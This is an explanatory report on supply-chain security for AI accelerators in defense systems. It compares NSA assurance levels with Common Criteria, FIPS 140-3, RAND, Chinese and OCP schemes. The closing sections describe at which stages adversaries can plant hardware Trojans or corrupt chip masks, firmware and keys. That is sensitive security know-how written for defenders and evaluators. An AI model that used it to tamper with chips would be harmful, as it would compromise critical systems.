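At LoA1, the adversary replaces the genuine software with a modified copy. The program protects itself by buying from authorized distributors, installing updates offline and working in a protected computing environment. It also calculates a hash of the software, a short number that changes if any part of the file changes, and compares it with a hash the maker has signed.

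From LoA2 upward, the adversary may also corrupt the software while the maker is writing it. The maker then signs the corrupted version in good faith and distributes it through the usual channels. NSA states that encryption, signatures and hashes have no value against this attack because they protect only delivery. It also considers proving that the whole software suite is clean impractical for a program. The program can instead compare the finished configuration file with the original code to confirm that they describe the same circuit. This is difficult because FPGA makers keep their file formats secret and the software rearranges the circuit to make it faster. NSA recommends comparing after each step of the process, so that each comparison has fewer changes to account for.

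Programs can also build the configuration file twice and compare the results, which NSA already lists as a protection at LoA1. At LoA3, the two copies of the software must come from different distributors and run on separate computers. If an adversary has tampered with one copy, the two files will probably differ. But if the software was corrupt when it left the maker, both copies would produce the same corrupt file, so NSA does not list repeated builds as a protection against that attack.

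Accelerator firmware has the same weakness, since a signature shows only that the firmware came from the maker. A program that uses FPGAs can compare the configuration file with code its own staff wrote, but a GPU buyer usually has no source code to compare the firmware with.

### Ready-made boards

The threat most relevant to buying an accelerator is a compromised ready-made board. NSA describes these boards as commercial products that combine FPGAs with computer processors, and says they are common in defense systems. The program does not control how they are made, so it has to rely mostly on checking them afterward.

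At LoA1, the program buys the board from an authorized distributor, confirms that the FPGAs are genuine and inspects the board. At LoA2, NSA wants an independent team to check the wiring around the FPGA, the settings stored in its permanent memory and any code the board's maker supplied.

At LoA3, NSA tells programs to have a defense supplier build the board, with cleared staff in a cleared facility, instead of using a commercial one. A program that cannot fully evaluate how a commercial board configures its FPGA should not use that board at this level.

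A program probably could not follow that advice for accelerators. A defense supplier can buy FPGAs and design a board around them, but even large server companies such as Dell build their AI servers around GPU boards from NVIDIA. The program would also need a great deal of help from NVIDIA to fully evaluate how a GPU loads its firmware. The protections for ready-made boards apply only to the FPGA and the connections and code that affect it. NSA explicitly excludes the board's other components, which on a GPU board would include the GPU.

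### When cleared staff may be compromised

At LoA1, NSA assumes the adversary has not compromised anyone with a security clearance, so a program can protect its design work by having cleared people do it in a cleared environment. At LoA2, NSA assumes that one cleared insider may be working for the adversary, and at LoA3 that several may be, possibly together.

Most of the work at LoA3 still requires clearances, but NSA no longer accepts them as sufficient, so independent people must also repeat or check the work. For instance, after one team has assembled the boards and loaded the configuration files, a separate cleared team confirms that the chips are genuine, the wiring is correct and the memory contains exactly what it should. The program sends the configuration data to each team directly, because if the assemblers passed it to the checkers, a single insider could corrupt both the boards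 and the copy used to check them. Opening the final configuration file requires two people.

The laboratory that inspects chips for counterfeits also needs checking. A compromised employee could send it only good chips, so NSA suggests that an automated process select the samples at random. The laboratory might throw the samples away and send back photographs of a genuine chip, so NSA tells programs to insist on getting the remains back. Programs can also include chips they know are bad among the samples. If the report doesn't mention those, either the laboratory or the person who receives its reports may be compromised.

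NSA acknowledges that these steps make false reports harder but do not rule them out. How much the steps help depends on how independent the teams are. Intelligence services choose whom to recruit, and one that already has an insider on the assembly team will try to find out who does the checking. So even if only one employee in a thousand is compromised, the chance that two particular people both are can be higher than the one in a million that random recruitment would give.

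An accelerator program could organize its own inspections this way, but not chip design or firmware development, where an insider could do the most damage, because the maker does that work internally.

### A chip family altered at design

Comparing a chip with the maker's layout files reveals changes made in the factory but not changes made to the design, because the layout files then contain the malicious circuit too and the chip matches them. NSA calls the search for such a circuit in finished hardware "near impossible" and says no practical amount of evaluation can guarantee that there isn't one.

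Engaging JFAC is therefore the only protection NSA lists against an FPGA family being altered at the design stage. If JFAC has already evaluated the family, it can share its findings. Otherwise, it tells the program what to look for and may ask the program to do part of the evaluation. JFAC also evaluates widely used families before anyone asks, choosing them partly from the reports on FPGA use that it requests from programs at every level.

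An FPGA can therefore reach LoA3 even if no one has ruled out a backdoor in its design. Reaching the level shows that the program took a list of precautions, including consulting the best-informed laboratories in the US government. How much weight their answer deserves depends on an evaluation that outsiders usually cannot see, because JFAC shares its findings at various levels of classification.

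The same remedy could in principle work for accelerators, and JFAC may well have examined some. The NSA page listing its public reports includes an evaluation of commercially available embedded FPGAs, which are blocks of programmable logic inside other chips, but none of a GPU. A government without access to JFAC would need its own laboratories.

JFAC also recommends newer FPGA families, because they fix old flaws and have better security features. In the same guide, NSA warns programs to be careful with newly released devices, since nobody has had time to find their flaws. A program can follow both pieces of advice by choosing a modern family that has been on sale for a few years. Buyers of AI accelerators usually want the newest chips they can get, so they would have to give up some performance to do the same.

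### Reviews after the system enters service

A chip can lose its level after the system is in use. NSA strongly recommends that each program decide in advance which events will trigger a new review of its protections, and says that these should include at least:

- changes to the system;
- a new supplier for a critical component, including the FPGA;
- changes to the FPGA design software, such as new releases and fixes;
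- changes in the threats the system faces;
- the discovery of new flaws in the FPGA.

If none of these happens, the chip keeps its level. If one does, the program compares its protections with the latest guidance for that event and adds new protections if the system is at risk, but it doesn't have to start over.

An FPGA in a missile might go for years without a trigger, while an AI server would have several every year. A firmware update is a change to the system, and an update that fixes security flaws, like the B300 release of August 2026, also means that someone has discovered them. The improvement in AI tools that search for flaws is a change in the threat. A program that followed the list would have to treat review as routine work with its own staff.

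When a program learns of a flaw, NSA lets it switch to another device, wait for the maker to release a fix, or decide that the flaw poses no significant risk to its system. The program should not accept a custom patch or a test version. Switching is rarely realistic for a cluster of several hundred GPUs, so the program will usually have to wait for a fix or decide that the risk is not significant.

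### The ASIC reports of August 2026

On August 25, 2026, NSA released two ASIC reports, the threat catalog and the practices for LoA1. It has not yet released the practices for LoA2 and LoA3. The hypothetical planning cluster described earlier was an LoA2 system, so its program would have a catalog of threats to its accelerators but no ASIC practices for its level.

The catalog's 18 categories cover chip development from the first idea to delivery. Rambus describes threats to the design requirements, design software, circuit designs bought from other companies, layout, manufacture, testing, packaging, delivery and user documentation. PQShield's *NSA releases best practices for security in ASIC development* adds that the catalog covers protection against side-channel attacks, which work out a secret from physical signs such as a chip's power use. PQShield has an interest in the subject because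 it sells cryptography for chips, but the point matters for any accelerator that has to keep a secret key from its owner.

According to Rambus, the LoA1 practices include planning for assurance, limiting access to the design by role, controlling the design software, and setting conditions that files must meet before they move to the next stage. As in the FPGA guides, a program can often choose among several protections.

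Most of these are instructions for a program that commissions an ASIC and can write them into the contract. A program that buys a finished GPU can ask NVIDIA whether it takes similar steps, but has little power to insist on them and no easy way to check the answer.

The scope of the reports is also a problem. According to Rambus, they deal mainly with a single die in a package. Multi-chip modules and 3D packages are outside the main scope, although some of the guidance may still apply to them. The reports were therefore not written for multi-die chips like NVIDIA's Rubin GPU. Firmware and software that run on the ASIC are also out of scope.

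NSA has written guidance for FPGA packages with several dies. Its LoA3 guide tells programs to examine every die and to take special care over the connections between them. Rambus argues that checking each die separately would not be enough, because one die may have access to another's resources and an attacker could use that access. Rambus benefits if customers worry about this, but the argument is good and much the same as the reasoning behind NSA's rule about connected components.

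NSA's FPGA guides also cover a little firmware. Some FPGAs contain ordinary processors, and the guides require the device to authenticate the first code these processors run. The program can extend this protection to later code if it needs to. The ASIC reports apparently do not include even this requirement, although an accelerator depends on its firmware at least as much as these FPGAs do.

### Accredited suppliers and custom chips

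The rule that custom defense chips must come from accredited suppliers is older than the levels. The Department of Defense included it in an earlier version of Instruction 5200.44, which dates from 2012, and issued the current version in February 2024.

The rule does not cover NVIDIA's ordinary data-center GPUs because they are not custom military chips. But it also applies to chips tailored for a specific military use, so it would probably cover a version of a GPU with circuits added for a missile-defense radar.

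One reason to treat custom chips differently is that their maker knows who will use them. Slides from NDIA, a defense industry association, quote a passage in the older instruction about managing supply-chain risk for components that the supplier can identify as having a defense use. A factory worker who wants to sabotage a military system cannot easily pick out the right GPU among hundreds of thousands going mostly to cloud companies.

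This anonymity protects against a targeted change in the factory, but it ends once a chip is labeled for shipment to a military address. It also does not protect against a backdoor that is in every chip and stays dormant until an adversary finds a chip in a system it wants to attack.

The rest of Instruction 5200.44 applies to a commercial GPU if the GPU is a critical component of a critical system. The instruction covers ordinary commercial purchases and spare parts as well as custom chips. It requires assurance consistent with the component's importance, intelligence analysis of the supplier, and tests for vulnerabilities in commodity hardware. It does not specify how much testing a complicated commercial chip needs.

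In its 2025 instruction on access to trusted chips, the Department of Defense acknowledges that it most often gets chips from a global supply chain. Its agencies can rely on accredited suppliers, evidence about the chip, a risk-based method approved by the head of the agency, or a combination of these. For accelerators, agencies have to rely on evidence or accept the risk.

Rambus reports that the ASIC practices combine the two approaches. They start from the requirement to use accredited suppliers, then recommend extra validation unless those suppliers do all of the chip's development and manufacturing. For a commercial GPU, that would mean extra validation of practically everything.

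### The missing guides for off-the-shelf parts

When NSA defined the levels in July 2022, it anticipated guides for off-the-shelf parts, which would be the natural place to explain how to validate a commercial GPU. More than four years later, none of the 14 reports on its public list is about off-the-shelf parts. Eight are about FPGAs, three explain how to review circuit designs bought from other companies, two are about ASICs, and one defines the levels. JFAC gives some documents to programs only on request, so unpublished guidance may exist.

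The FPGA guides are a poor substitute because they assume the program controls the design. At LoA3, for example, a program may use a third-party circuit design only if it can read the source code, and two cleared people must review the design unless JFAC already has. A GPU contains many third-party designs that the buyer does not see.

The difference is greatest for the configuration file, which plays the same role in an FPGA that firmware plays in a GPU. NSA requires the FPGA to authenticate the file every time it loads, and tells the program to generate the keys itself and store them in a secure device it controls. To make the FPGA accept a false file, an outsider would have to steal a key from the program or break the authentication. NVIDIA holds the signing keys for its GPU firmware, so a program that buys its GPUs has to trust NVIDIA to protect those keys and has no say in what NVIDIA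 signs.

A useful guide for off-the-shelf accelerators would therefore have to focus on what a buyer can demand or check. It might specify which documents the maker should provide, which tests an independent laboratory should run on the firmware, and which connections a program should cut if the documents or test results are unsatisfactory. It could also state the highest level at which a program may use a chip whose design and firmware nobody outside the maker has reviewed. NSA has already set a similar limit for commercial boards at LoA3.

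### Guidance for each part of an accelerator

Guidance from outside the levels fills part of the gap. DSC iTC's *cPP DSC V2.0* sets Common Criteria requirements for security components that are embedded in larger devices and have their own isolated firmware. The security processor in a GPU seems to fit that description, so its maker could have it certified. DoD (2024) requires prevention, early detection and reporting of counterfeits for all materiel in the defense supply chain, including commercial chips. Instruction 5200.44 covers software patches and configuration in general terms, and standards bodies publish advice on protecting firmware. But none of this guidance specifies what a program should do differently at LoA1, LoA2 and LoA3.

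The table applies to a commercial accelerator in a critical US defense system. Instruction 5200.44's general duty to manage risk applies to every critical component in that system.

| Part | NSA guidance tied to the levels | Other public guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits of a compute die | ASIC threat catalog and LoA1 practices, which a buyer of finished chips can apply only in part; no practices for LoA2 or LoA3 yet | Accredited-supplier rule, but only for custom or military versions |
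| Package that joins several dies | Outside the main scope of the ASIC reports, according to Rambus; some advice may apply | Counterfeit policy |
| Memory stacks | No guide for off-the-shelf memory | Counterfeit policy |
| Security processor and its permanent code | ASIC reports for the circuits; code out of scope | Common Criteria requirements, if the maker seeks certification |
| Firmware loaded from the board or the driver package | Out of scope of the ASIC reports, according to Rambus | General rules on patches and configuration; general firmware standards |
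| FPGAs and CPLDs on the board | FPGA guides for all three levels, though the board's maker usually controls the configuration file | Counterfeit policy |
| Circuit board | FPGA guides, but only for connections and code that affect an FPGA | Separate defense program for printed circuit boards |
| Management controller, network card and power supplies | No guide for off-the-shelf parts | Counterfeit policy; general firmware standards |

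## What other grading schemes measure

NSA grades a system by the harm that could come from it, and the grade determines how strong an attacker the program must plan for. Most other schemes cover only part of this. Safety engineers grade how bad a failure would be. Security laboratories grade how much evidence they have examined, how much effort an attack would take, or both. Nearly all the scales run from a low number or letter to a high one, so they look alike, but a Level 2 on one scale is not equivalent to a Level 2 on another.

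| Scheme | What gets the grade | What a higher grade means |
|---|---|---|
| DO-254 | Electronics in aircraft | Failure would do more harm, so the maker followed stricter development rules |
| ISO 26262 | Safety functions in cars | The same |
| Common Criteria, assurance level | IT products | A laboratory examined more evidence |
| Common Criteria, vulnerability analysis | IT products | The product withstood attacks that take more effort |
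| FIPS 140-3 | Modules that encrypt data and hold keys | The module has stronger protections, including physical ones |
| RAND security levels | Organizations that hold AI models | Their security would probably stop a stronger attacker |
| China's "secure and reliable" evaluation | Chips, operating systems and databases | The maker met stricter demands, many of them about domestic control |
| OCP S.A.F.E. | Firmware of data-center devices | No grade, though reviews differ in scope |

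### Safety grades

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe accept DO-254 as a way to show that airborne electronics are safe. Its five levels range from A, for hardware whose failure could cause a crash, to E, for hardware whose failure would not affect safety. The maker of a Level A part has to document and verify its design much more thoroughly than the maker of a Level D part.

ISO 26262 does something similar for cars, with grades from ASIL A to ASIL D. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for the driver to stay in control (1 to 3). The standard's lookup table is equivalent to adding the three ratings. A total of 7 gives ASIL A and the maximum of 10 gives ASIL D. Sudden loss of steering at highway speed would get 10. Factories, railways and power plants use a more general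 standard, IEC 61508, which has four levels. 中华网's *全球首款！国产Rust虚拟化软件拿下国际功能安全“黄金证书”* (2026), a promotional article on a Chinese news portal, explains that each higher level requires stricter control over the risk of failure.

These grades are weak evidence that a chip resists subversion. Many ASIL D chips, for example, contain two identical processor cores that run the same instructions, plus a circuit that compares their results. If a stray particle flips a bit in one core, the results differ and the chip switches to a safe state. Measures like this help makers meet ASIL D's target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. But if an adversary added a few lines to the firmware that release the brakes when a certain radio message arrives, both cores would run those lines and get the same result. The circuit would detect no difference, and the random failure rate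 would stay the same.

Safety work still has some value against sabotage. At the highest levels, engineers trace each part of the design back to a written requirement, so they might notice a function that has none. But the process depends on those engineers being honest. The car and aircraft industries therefore have separate security standards.

### Common Criteria

Bao (2019), in *Supporting Environment for IT System Security Evaluation*, describes the Common Criteria as two international standards, ISO/IEC 15408 and ISO/IEC 18045. The first contains the requirements, and the second sets out how evaluators check them.

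The maker first writes a security target, a document that defines the product's boundary, the threats it should withstand and the functions that protect it. A licensed laboratory checks the product against this document, and a national authority issues the certificate. The evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, determines how much the laboratory examines. At EAL1, it mostly tests whether the product's functions behave as described. At EAL4, it also reviews the design and at least a sample of the source code or circuit description. At EAL7, the maker must supply mathematical proofs about the design.

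A higher EAL means a more thorough evaluation of the parts the maker put inside the evaluation boundary. A GPU maker could get EAL5 for the security processor and leave out the other microcontrollers, the driver firmware and the arithmetic circuits. A buyer who saw only "EAL5" on a data sheet might easily think it applied to the whole GPU.

The strength of attack that a product can withstand has its own scale. For each attack that works, the laboratory adds up points for five factors:

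| Factor | Least | Most |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A day or less: 0 | More than six months: 19 |
| Expertise | None: 0 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public: 0 | Known to a handful of people: 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Several kinds of custom equipment: 9 |

If any attack scores below 10, the product is too weak for a rating. A product passes the hardest vulnerability analysis, which EAL6 and EAL7 require, only if every successful attack scores at least 25. Makers can also choose this analysis at a lower EAL, as smart card makers often do. Laboratories score smart cards with a special version of the table, which counts the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it.

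In a hypothetical attack on an accelerator's firmware, the attacker has bought the chip, so access is unlimited, and uses only public information. One expert (6 points) needs seven weeks (7) and specialized laboratory equipment (4). The total is 17, which is enough for the product to pass the analysis that comes with EAL4. If an AI model lets a merely proficient engineer (3) do the same work in five days (1), the total falls to 8 and the product fails even the easiest analysis, although the chip hasn't changed. NSA's labor thresholds have the same problem, but here a single attack drops from a respectable rating to none.

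The table also shows how much the two schemes differ. An attack that takes six specialists a year uses six person-years, so it can still count as an LoA1 attack, the easiest kind in NSA's scheme. In the Common Criteria, the same attack scores 19 for time and 6 for expertise. The total of 25 is more than a product has to withstand under even the hardest Common Criteria analysis, so it would be a serious mistake for a program to treat the top Common Criteria grade as proof that a chip meets LoA1.

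Laboratories also miss attacks. Thomas Roche's 2024 paper *EUCLEAK* describes how to extract a secret key from Infineon's security chips by measuring their electromagnetic emissions during signing. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level. These chips are far simpler than a GPU's security processor, and their industry has worked with evaluators for decades.

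Governments do not fully accept each other's certificates. The international recognition agreement covers evaluations up to EAL2 and evaluations against certain shared lists of requirements. A group of European countries recognizes higher levels for some products. The United States has largely stopped using EALs for commercial products and instead evaluates them against standard requirements for each product type. One example is the requirements for embedded security components, which might suit a GPU's security processor.

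### FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is a US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data, check signatures and hold keys. US federal agencies must use validated modules when they protect sensitive information with cryptography. An independent laboratory tests each module, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart run the validation program.

The standard has four levels. Level 1 requires correct, approved algorithms but little physical protection. Level 2 adds a way to detect tampering, such as a seal or coating that shows damage if someone opens the module. Level 3 requires a stronger enclosure, and a module with a removable cover must erase its keys when someone opens it. Level 4 is for modules in places where an attacker can work undisturbed, and adds protection against abnormal voltage and temperature, which attackers use to cause errors. Laboratories grade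 several areas separately, and the module's overall level is the lowest of those grades.

Level 2 makes tampering visible, so a government that guards its own accelerators can have inspectors look for damage. When an exported chip must keep a key from its owner, only the owner is there to see a broken seal, so the chip needs something closer to Level 4, which few products of any kind reach.

Even a Level 4 certificate would cover only the module. An accelerator could encrypt its traffic correctly while a malicious circuit elsewhere on the die copied the data before encryption.

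### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the US research institute RAND, proposes a scale for AI companies. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model. The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to five kinds of attacker. An organization is at SL3 if it could probably stop an attack by about ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million. The SL4 attacker is more like an organization of a hundred people with a year, $10 million and a state's existing infrastructure. The SL5 attacker is a thousand people with years to work, up to $1 billion and techniques well ahead of public research.

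RAND's SL3 attacker falls within NSA's labor limit for LoA1, which is six person-years. The SL4 attacker has about 100 person-years, twice NSA's limit for LoA2. By labor, then, the middle of RAND's scale roughly matches the bottom of NSA's, although RAND defines attackers by their resources and NSA also considers their access and what the attack achieves.

The higher levels depend on hardware. Nevo and colleagues recommend confidential computing, in which the processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the server's administrators cannot read. Against the strongest attackers, they also recommend physical limits on how much data can leave the building, isolated networks, and new devices that run a model but cannot release its weights. These devices would resemble the hardware security modules that banks use to store cryptographic keys. They expected such measures to take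 years and thought an organization would probably need help from government security agencies to reach SL5.

RAND's levels measure protection against theft, though, and an adversary who wants the military planning cluster to underestimate fuel does not have to steal anything. Many of the same protections would make that attack harder, but an organization could reach a high level without anyone checking whether the accelerator computes what it should. Confidential computing also relies on the accelerator's own firmware and keys, so a government cannot use RAND's level as evidence that those are sound.

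### China's "secure and reliable" evaluation

China's government grades AI chips through an evaluation called 安全可靠测评, usually translated as "secure and reliable". The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center leads the program, which it runs with a second state center that handles assessments related to state secrets. The program previously covered products such as processors, operating systems and databases. Digitimes' *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* (2026) reports that AI training and inference chips became a separate category in the results of May 26, 2026.

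All nine chips on that first list received Level I, the lowest of three levels. *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List* (Li, 2026) explains that the certificates last three years and give chips access to critical sectors. Cambricon, one of China's best-known AI chip makers, was not on the list, but this does not necessarily mean its chips failed. Tom's Hardware's *China certifies nine domestic AI chips for government procurement* cites an anonymous source who said companies choose whether to submit their products, and notes that Cambricon was already on a separate state procurement list.

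The next results came out on September 20. Huawei's Ascend 950 became the first AI chip to reach Level II, and Kunlunxin's M100 received Level I. The results also included the first Level III grades for general-purpose processors.

The criteria cover the developer as well as the product. MLex's *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (2026) lists core technologies, security safeguards and long-term prospects among the criteria. The technology journalist 陶 (2026), in *从安全可靠测评名单，看国产处理器真实水位*, gives more detail from version 4.0 of the evaluation guide. At Level III, the evaluators consider whether the key stages of design, development and production take place in China, whether the maker has the rights to the technology it uses, and whether it can keep supplying the chip. They also consider how the maker discloses known risks and maintains the product after sale.

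These criteria favor independence from foreign suppliers. Two of the processors at Level III come from Loongson, which designed its own instruction set, the basic commands that software gives a processor. Hygon's processors, which use the x86 instruction set under license, are at Level II. 陶 doubts that this arrangement would pass Level III, which examines domestic development more closely. Favoring independence makes sense for a government that fears sanctions, because they could leave it unable to buy or repair foreign chips. It also makes some kinds of foreign interference harder, but even an entirely Chinese chip can have badly written firmware.

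Kylinsoft, a Chinese software company, has had products assessed under both this evaluation and a safety standard, IEC 61508. The German certifier TÜV SÜD gave its virtualization software SIL3, the standard's second-highest level. According to 中华网's *银河麒麟高级服务器操作系统V11 SP1通过安全可靠测评II级评定* (2026), its server operating system has Level II in the Chinese evaluation, for which the evaluators considered technical autonomy, security, the supply chain and long-term service, whereas TÜV SÜD had no reason to consider where Kylinsoft's suppliers were.

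China also has accelerator standards that are more technical than the procurement grade. Digital Policy Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, covers a guide that the national cybersecurity standards committee adopted in January 2026. The guide sets basic and enhanced requirements in seven areas, including firmware. An industry association's standard, 中国网络空间安全协会's *数据中心人工智能加速芯片安全技术规范* (2025), took effect on May 28, 2026, two days after the first list of AI chips. If a laboratory published results against either document, a buyer could probably learn more about resistance to attack from them than from the procurement grade.

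The evaluation center seems to treat depth of evidence separately. 中国信息安全测评中心's *信息技术产品分级评估业务白皮书* (2017) describes a different service for grading IT products, and the center has published guides to the documents a developer must supply for EAL4 and EAL5, levels also used in the Common Criteria.

### Firmware reviews through the Open Compute Project

Unlike these schemes, the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) program concentrates on firmware, the part of an accelerator that changes most often. The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that develops shared designs for data-center hardware, runs the program, which covers the firmware of GPUs, other processors, network controllers and storage devices.

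Cloud companies had been hiring outside experts to audit their suppliers' firmware for some time, but according to Microsoft, each audit usually gave assurance to only one data-center operator. Microsoft and Google therefore worked with OCP on a common procedure. OCP's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2024) involves a device vendor, an approved review company and the cloud providers that use the results.

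A review begins with a threat model, which describes what an attacker might want and how they could reach it. The reviewers use it to decide where to look. At the end, they give the vendor a confidential full report and sign a short one for publication. The short report lists the remaining flaws with a severity score for each. It also includes the firmware's hash, so customers can check whether their machines have the version the reviewers examined. When the vendor releases an update, the reviewers can examine just the changes.

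OCP S.A.F.E. reviews have three scopes. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) describes the third, which covers resistance to physical attacks on parts such as the root of trust and the circuits that hold long-term secrets. Ideally, the reviewers also read the code that describes those circuits. IOActive sells these reviews, but its description shows that an ordinary firmware review doesn't cover physical attacks.

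NCC Group, another review company, stresses that no device passes or fails. A published report shows that somebody competent followed a standard procedure, and the customer has to decide whether the remaining flaws are acceptable. This is less convenient than a grade but harder to misread. A review paid for by the vendor is still weaker evidence that the vendor itself can be trusted, since the vendor supplies the source code. A government that suspects the vendor would want to confirm that this code produces the firmware on the chips.

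### Certificates that accelerators hold

Certificates for accelerators are starting to appear, mostly at low levels or for one part of the machine.

| Product | Scheme | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 GPU | FIPS 140-3 | Level 2 |
| Security controller in NVIDIA's Vera | FIPS 140-3 | Under review in early November 2026 |
| AMD Versal ACAP | FIPS 140-3 | In laboratory testing in late November 2026 |
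| Huawei Ascend 950 | China's evaluation | Level II |
| Huawei Ascend 310 and 910, Alibaba Zhenwu M530 and M890, Biren 166, Hygon DCU-3G, Iluvatar CoreX KCC-V100X, MetaX MXC600, Moore Threads PH100, Kunlunxin M100 | China's evaluation | Level I |

The H100's FIPS 140-3 certificate is number 5446, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, the consultant that helped NVIDIA obtain the certificate. The announcement names the whole GPU and doesn't specify which part the certificate covers. FIPS 140-3 is a standard for cryptographic modules, so a buyer should look up the boundary in the module's public security policy and assume that the arithmetic circuits have had no comparable examination.

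Validation is also slow. The *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* from sec-certs, a project that collects public certification records, shows that the H100 entered testing in February 2024 and was still on the list in August 2025. By then, NVIDIA was selling the next generation. AMD's Versal, a chip that combines programmable logic with processors, has been in testing since August 2025, according to NIST's *IUT List* (2026).

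NVIDIA may find it easier to certify a smaller part. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* tracks the cryptographic module of the Vera PSC (Platform Security Controller), which NVIDIA describes as an embedded security engine. Vera is the CPU that accompanies the Rubin GPU. The module was on NIST's list by August 21, 2026, and entered review on September 16. A certificate would be useful evidence about how Vera handles keys, but it would not cover the Rubin GPU.

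FIPS certificates apply to particular versions of the hardware and firmware. An operator may therefore have to choose between installing a security fix that the certificate doesn't cover and keeping certified firmware with a known flaw. This will happen often, because vendors release firmware several times a year and testing takes a year and a half. OCP's review of changes suits accelerators better in this respect.

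### The case for and against one scale

NIST held a workshop on hardware security standards in January 2026. The agenda (NIST, 2026) included a talk on attacks against AI inference chips and another on how to make security assurance scale. *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (Rekhi, Goren and Guo, 2026), numbered IR 8615, summarizes the results and calls for unified, interoperable and evidence-based models of trust. NIST's announcement of that report, *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026), lists five priorities. The one on standards and governance includes "tiered assurance approaches" and guidance for AI hardware and for chiplets, the separate dies that share a package. AI hardware and chiplets are two of the gaps in NSA's ASIC reports.

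The report records what the participants wanted and is not binding. NIST has also published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines threats and security gaps in AI data centers and makes basic recommendations.

One scale for everyone would save much duplicated work. The same GPU goes to cloud companies, banks and armies in dozens of countries, and its maker would rather explain the firmware to one laboratory than to twenty. A ministry with no chip experts could also require a certain grade in its contracts, which would give makers a commercial reason to reach it. The workshop's participants proposed using procurement requirements this way.

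中华网's *出海合规* (2026), a promotional article about a testing laboratory, describes Chinese car-chip makers that have to satisfy both domestic cryptography rules and international evaluations. A laboratory accredited for both can run many of the tests once and use the results for both, but the international report does not replace the approval a car needs in China.

A single grade for accelerators would have bigger problems, starting with how to combine the grades of the parts. If the overall grade were the lowest of the separate ones, as in FIPS 140-3, almost every accelerator would get the bottom grade, because some part of its firmware has had no outside review, and the grade would not help buyers choose between them. An average could hide a badly written management controller if the root of trust were excellent. No laboratory can grade the harm that a failure would cause, since that depends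 on the buyer's system.

Governments also disagree about what makes a chip trustworthy. China gives credit for domestic design and production, and the US Department of Defense accredits its own suppliers for custom military chips. Neither approach is unreasonable, but a scale that ignored ownership would omit each government's main concern, while one that included it would rank Huawei and NVIDIA differently in Beijing and Washington.

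A shared format for evidence seems more realistic than a shared grade. For each part of an accelerator, it could report what the laboratory examined, which firmware version it tested, and how much effort the best attack known on a given date took. The date matters because AI tools are making some of these attacks easier every few months. Each government could then judge the supplier and the potential harm for itself. Some cooperation of this kind already exists. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a Chinese industry newsletter from 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, reports that Huawei led the work on the first international standard for the security of AI computing platforms, which the European standards body ETSI published in mid-2026.

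## How chips are tampered with and how tampering is found

An evaluation can only be as good as its methods for finding tampering. Researchers have found a handful of changed gates among more than a million by taking chips apart and comparing them with their design files. But this method can't detect a change that looks the same as the original under a microscope, and it is useless if the adversary changed the design files too. A buyer's chance of finding tampering therefore depends on who did it and when.

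### Who can change a chip, and when

Most companies that sell advanced chips have other companies manufacture them. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual division of work. The chip company writes the design as code and adds blocks it has bought from other companies. It or sometimes a contractor then turns the code into a layout, which gives the exact geometry of every transistor and wire, and the chip company sends the layout file to a factory. The finished chips are tested, packaged, shipped and, in the case of AI accelerators, assembled into servers.

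| Stage | Who has access | What could change | Which chips it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought-in circuit designs | The supplier's engineers | A hidden function in a ready-made block | Every chip that contains the block |
| Design and design tools | The chip company's engineers, contractors, toolmakers | The logic itself, or the circuit the tools produce from it | Every chip of that design |
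| Layout files and masks | Layout contractors, anyone who can reach the files, mask makers | Individual gates and wires | Every chip made with those masks |
| Fabrication | Factory staff | Gates, wires or the chemical treatment of the silicon | All chips, or some batches |
| Test | Factory staff or a test contractor | Test results, debugging access, secret keys | Any chip the testers handle |
| Packaging | Packaging company | An extra die, or different connections | All chips, or selected ones |
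| Shipping | Carriers, distributors, resellers | Swapped or modified chips | Selected deliveries |
| Server assembly | Board and server makers | Extra or substituted parts, firmware | Selected servers |

A factory prints each layer of a chip through a patterned plate called a mask. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that an adversary could corrupt the masks by altering the layout file on its way to the factory, breaking into the factory's file storage, or working at the factory with access to the files. The factory would then produce the altered chip by its normal procedure, and nobody else there would have to know.

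In a NIST paper, *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) consider a malicious designer more dangerous than a malicious manufacturer. They give a hardware Trojan a score of 10 if designers, manufacturers and integrators (who combine a company's own blocks with bought-in ones) plant it together, 8 if the manufacturer isn't involved, and 6 if the designer isn't. They reason that a designer knows the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that almost never occurs by accident, while a manufacturer has to add hardware to a finished layout, where someone might notice it.

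The scores are judgments and only rank the threats. The argument about manufacturers is also weaker than it looks, because the two best-known laboratory Trojans of this kind need one extra gate or none.

Nobody can add circuits to a die during testing, but Rekhi and colleagues call that stage critical because a dishonest tester can pass chips that should have failed. The maker also loads secret keys into its chips at about this time, and anyone who copied a chip's keys could later impersonate the chip without altering it.

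Once the die is in its package, an adversary can no longer change its circuits but can still add a component beside it. An accelerator's package already holds several dies and memory stacks, so an extra die would probably stand out less there than in a simple chip. A server has even more places to hide one because its boards carry thousands of small parts. Some sit on the connections through which other components load their firmware.

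### Trojans that researchers have built

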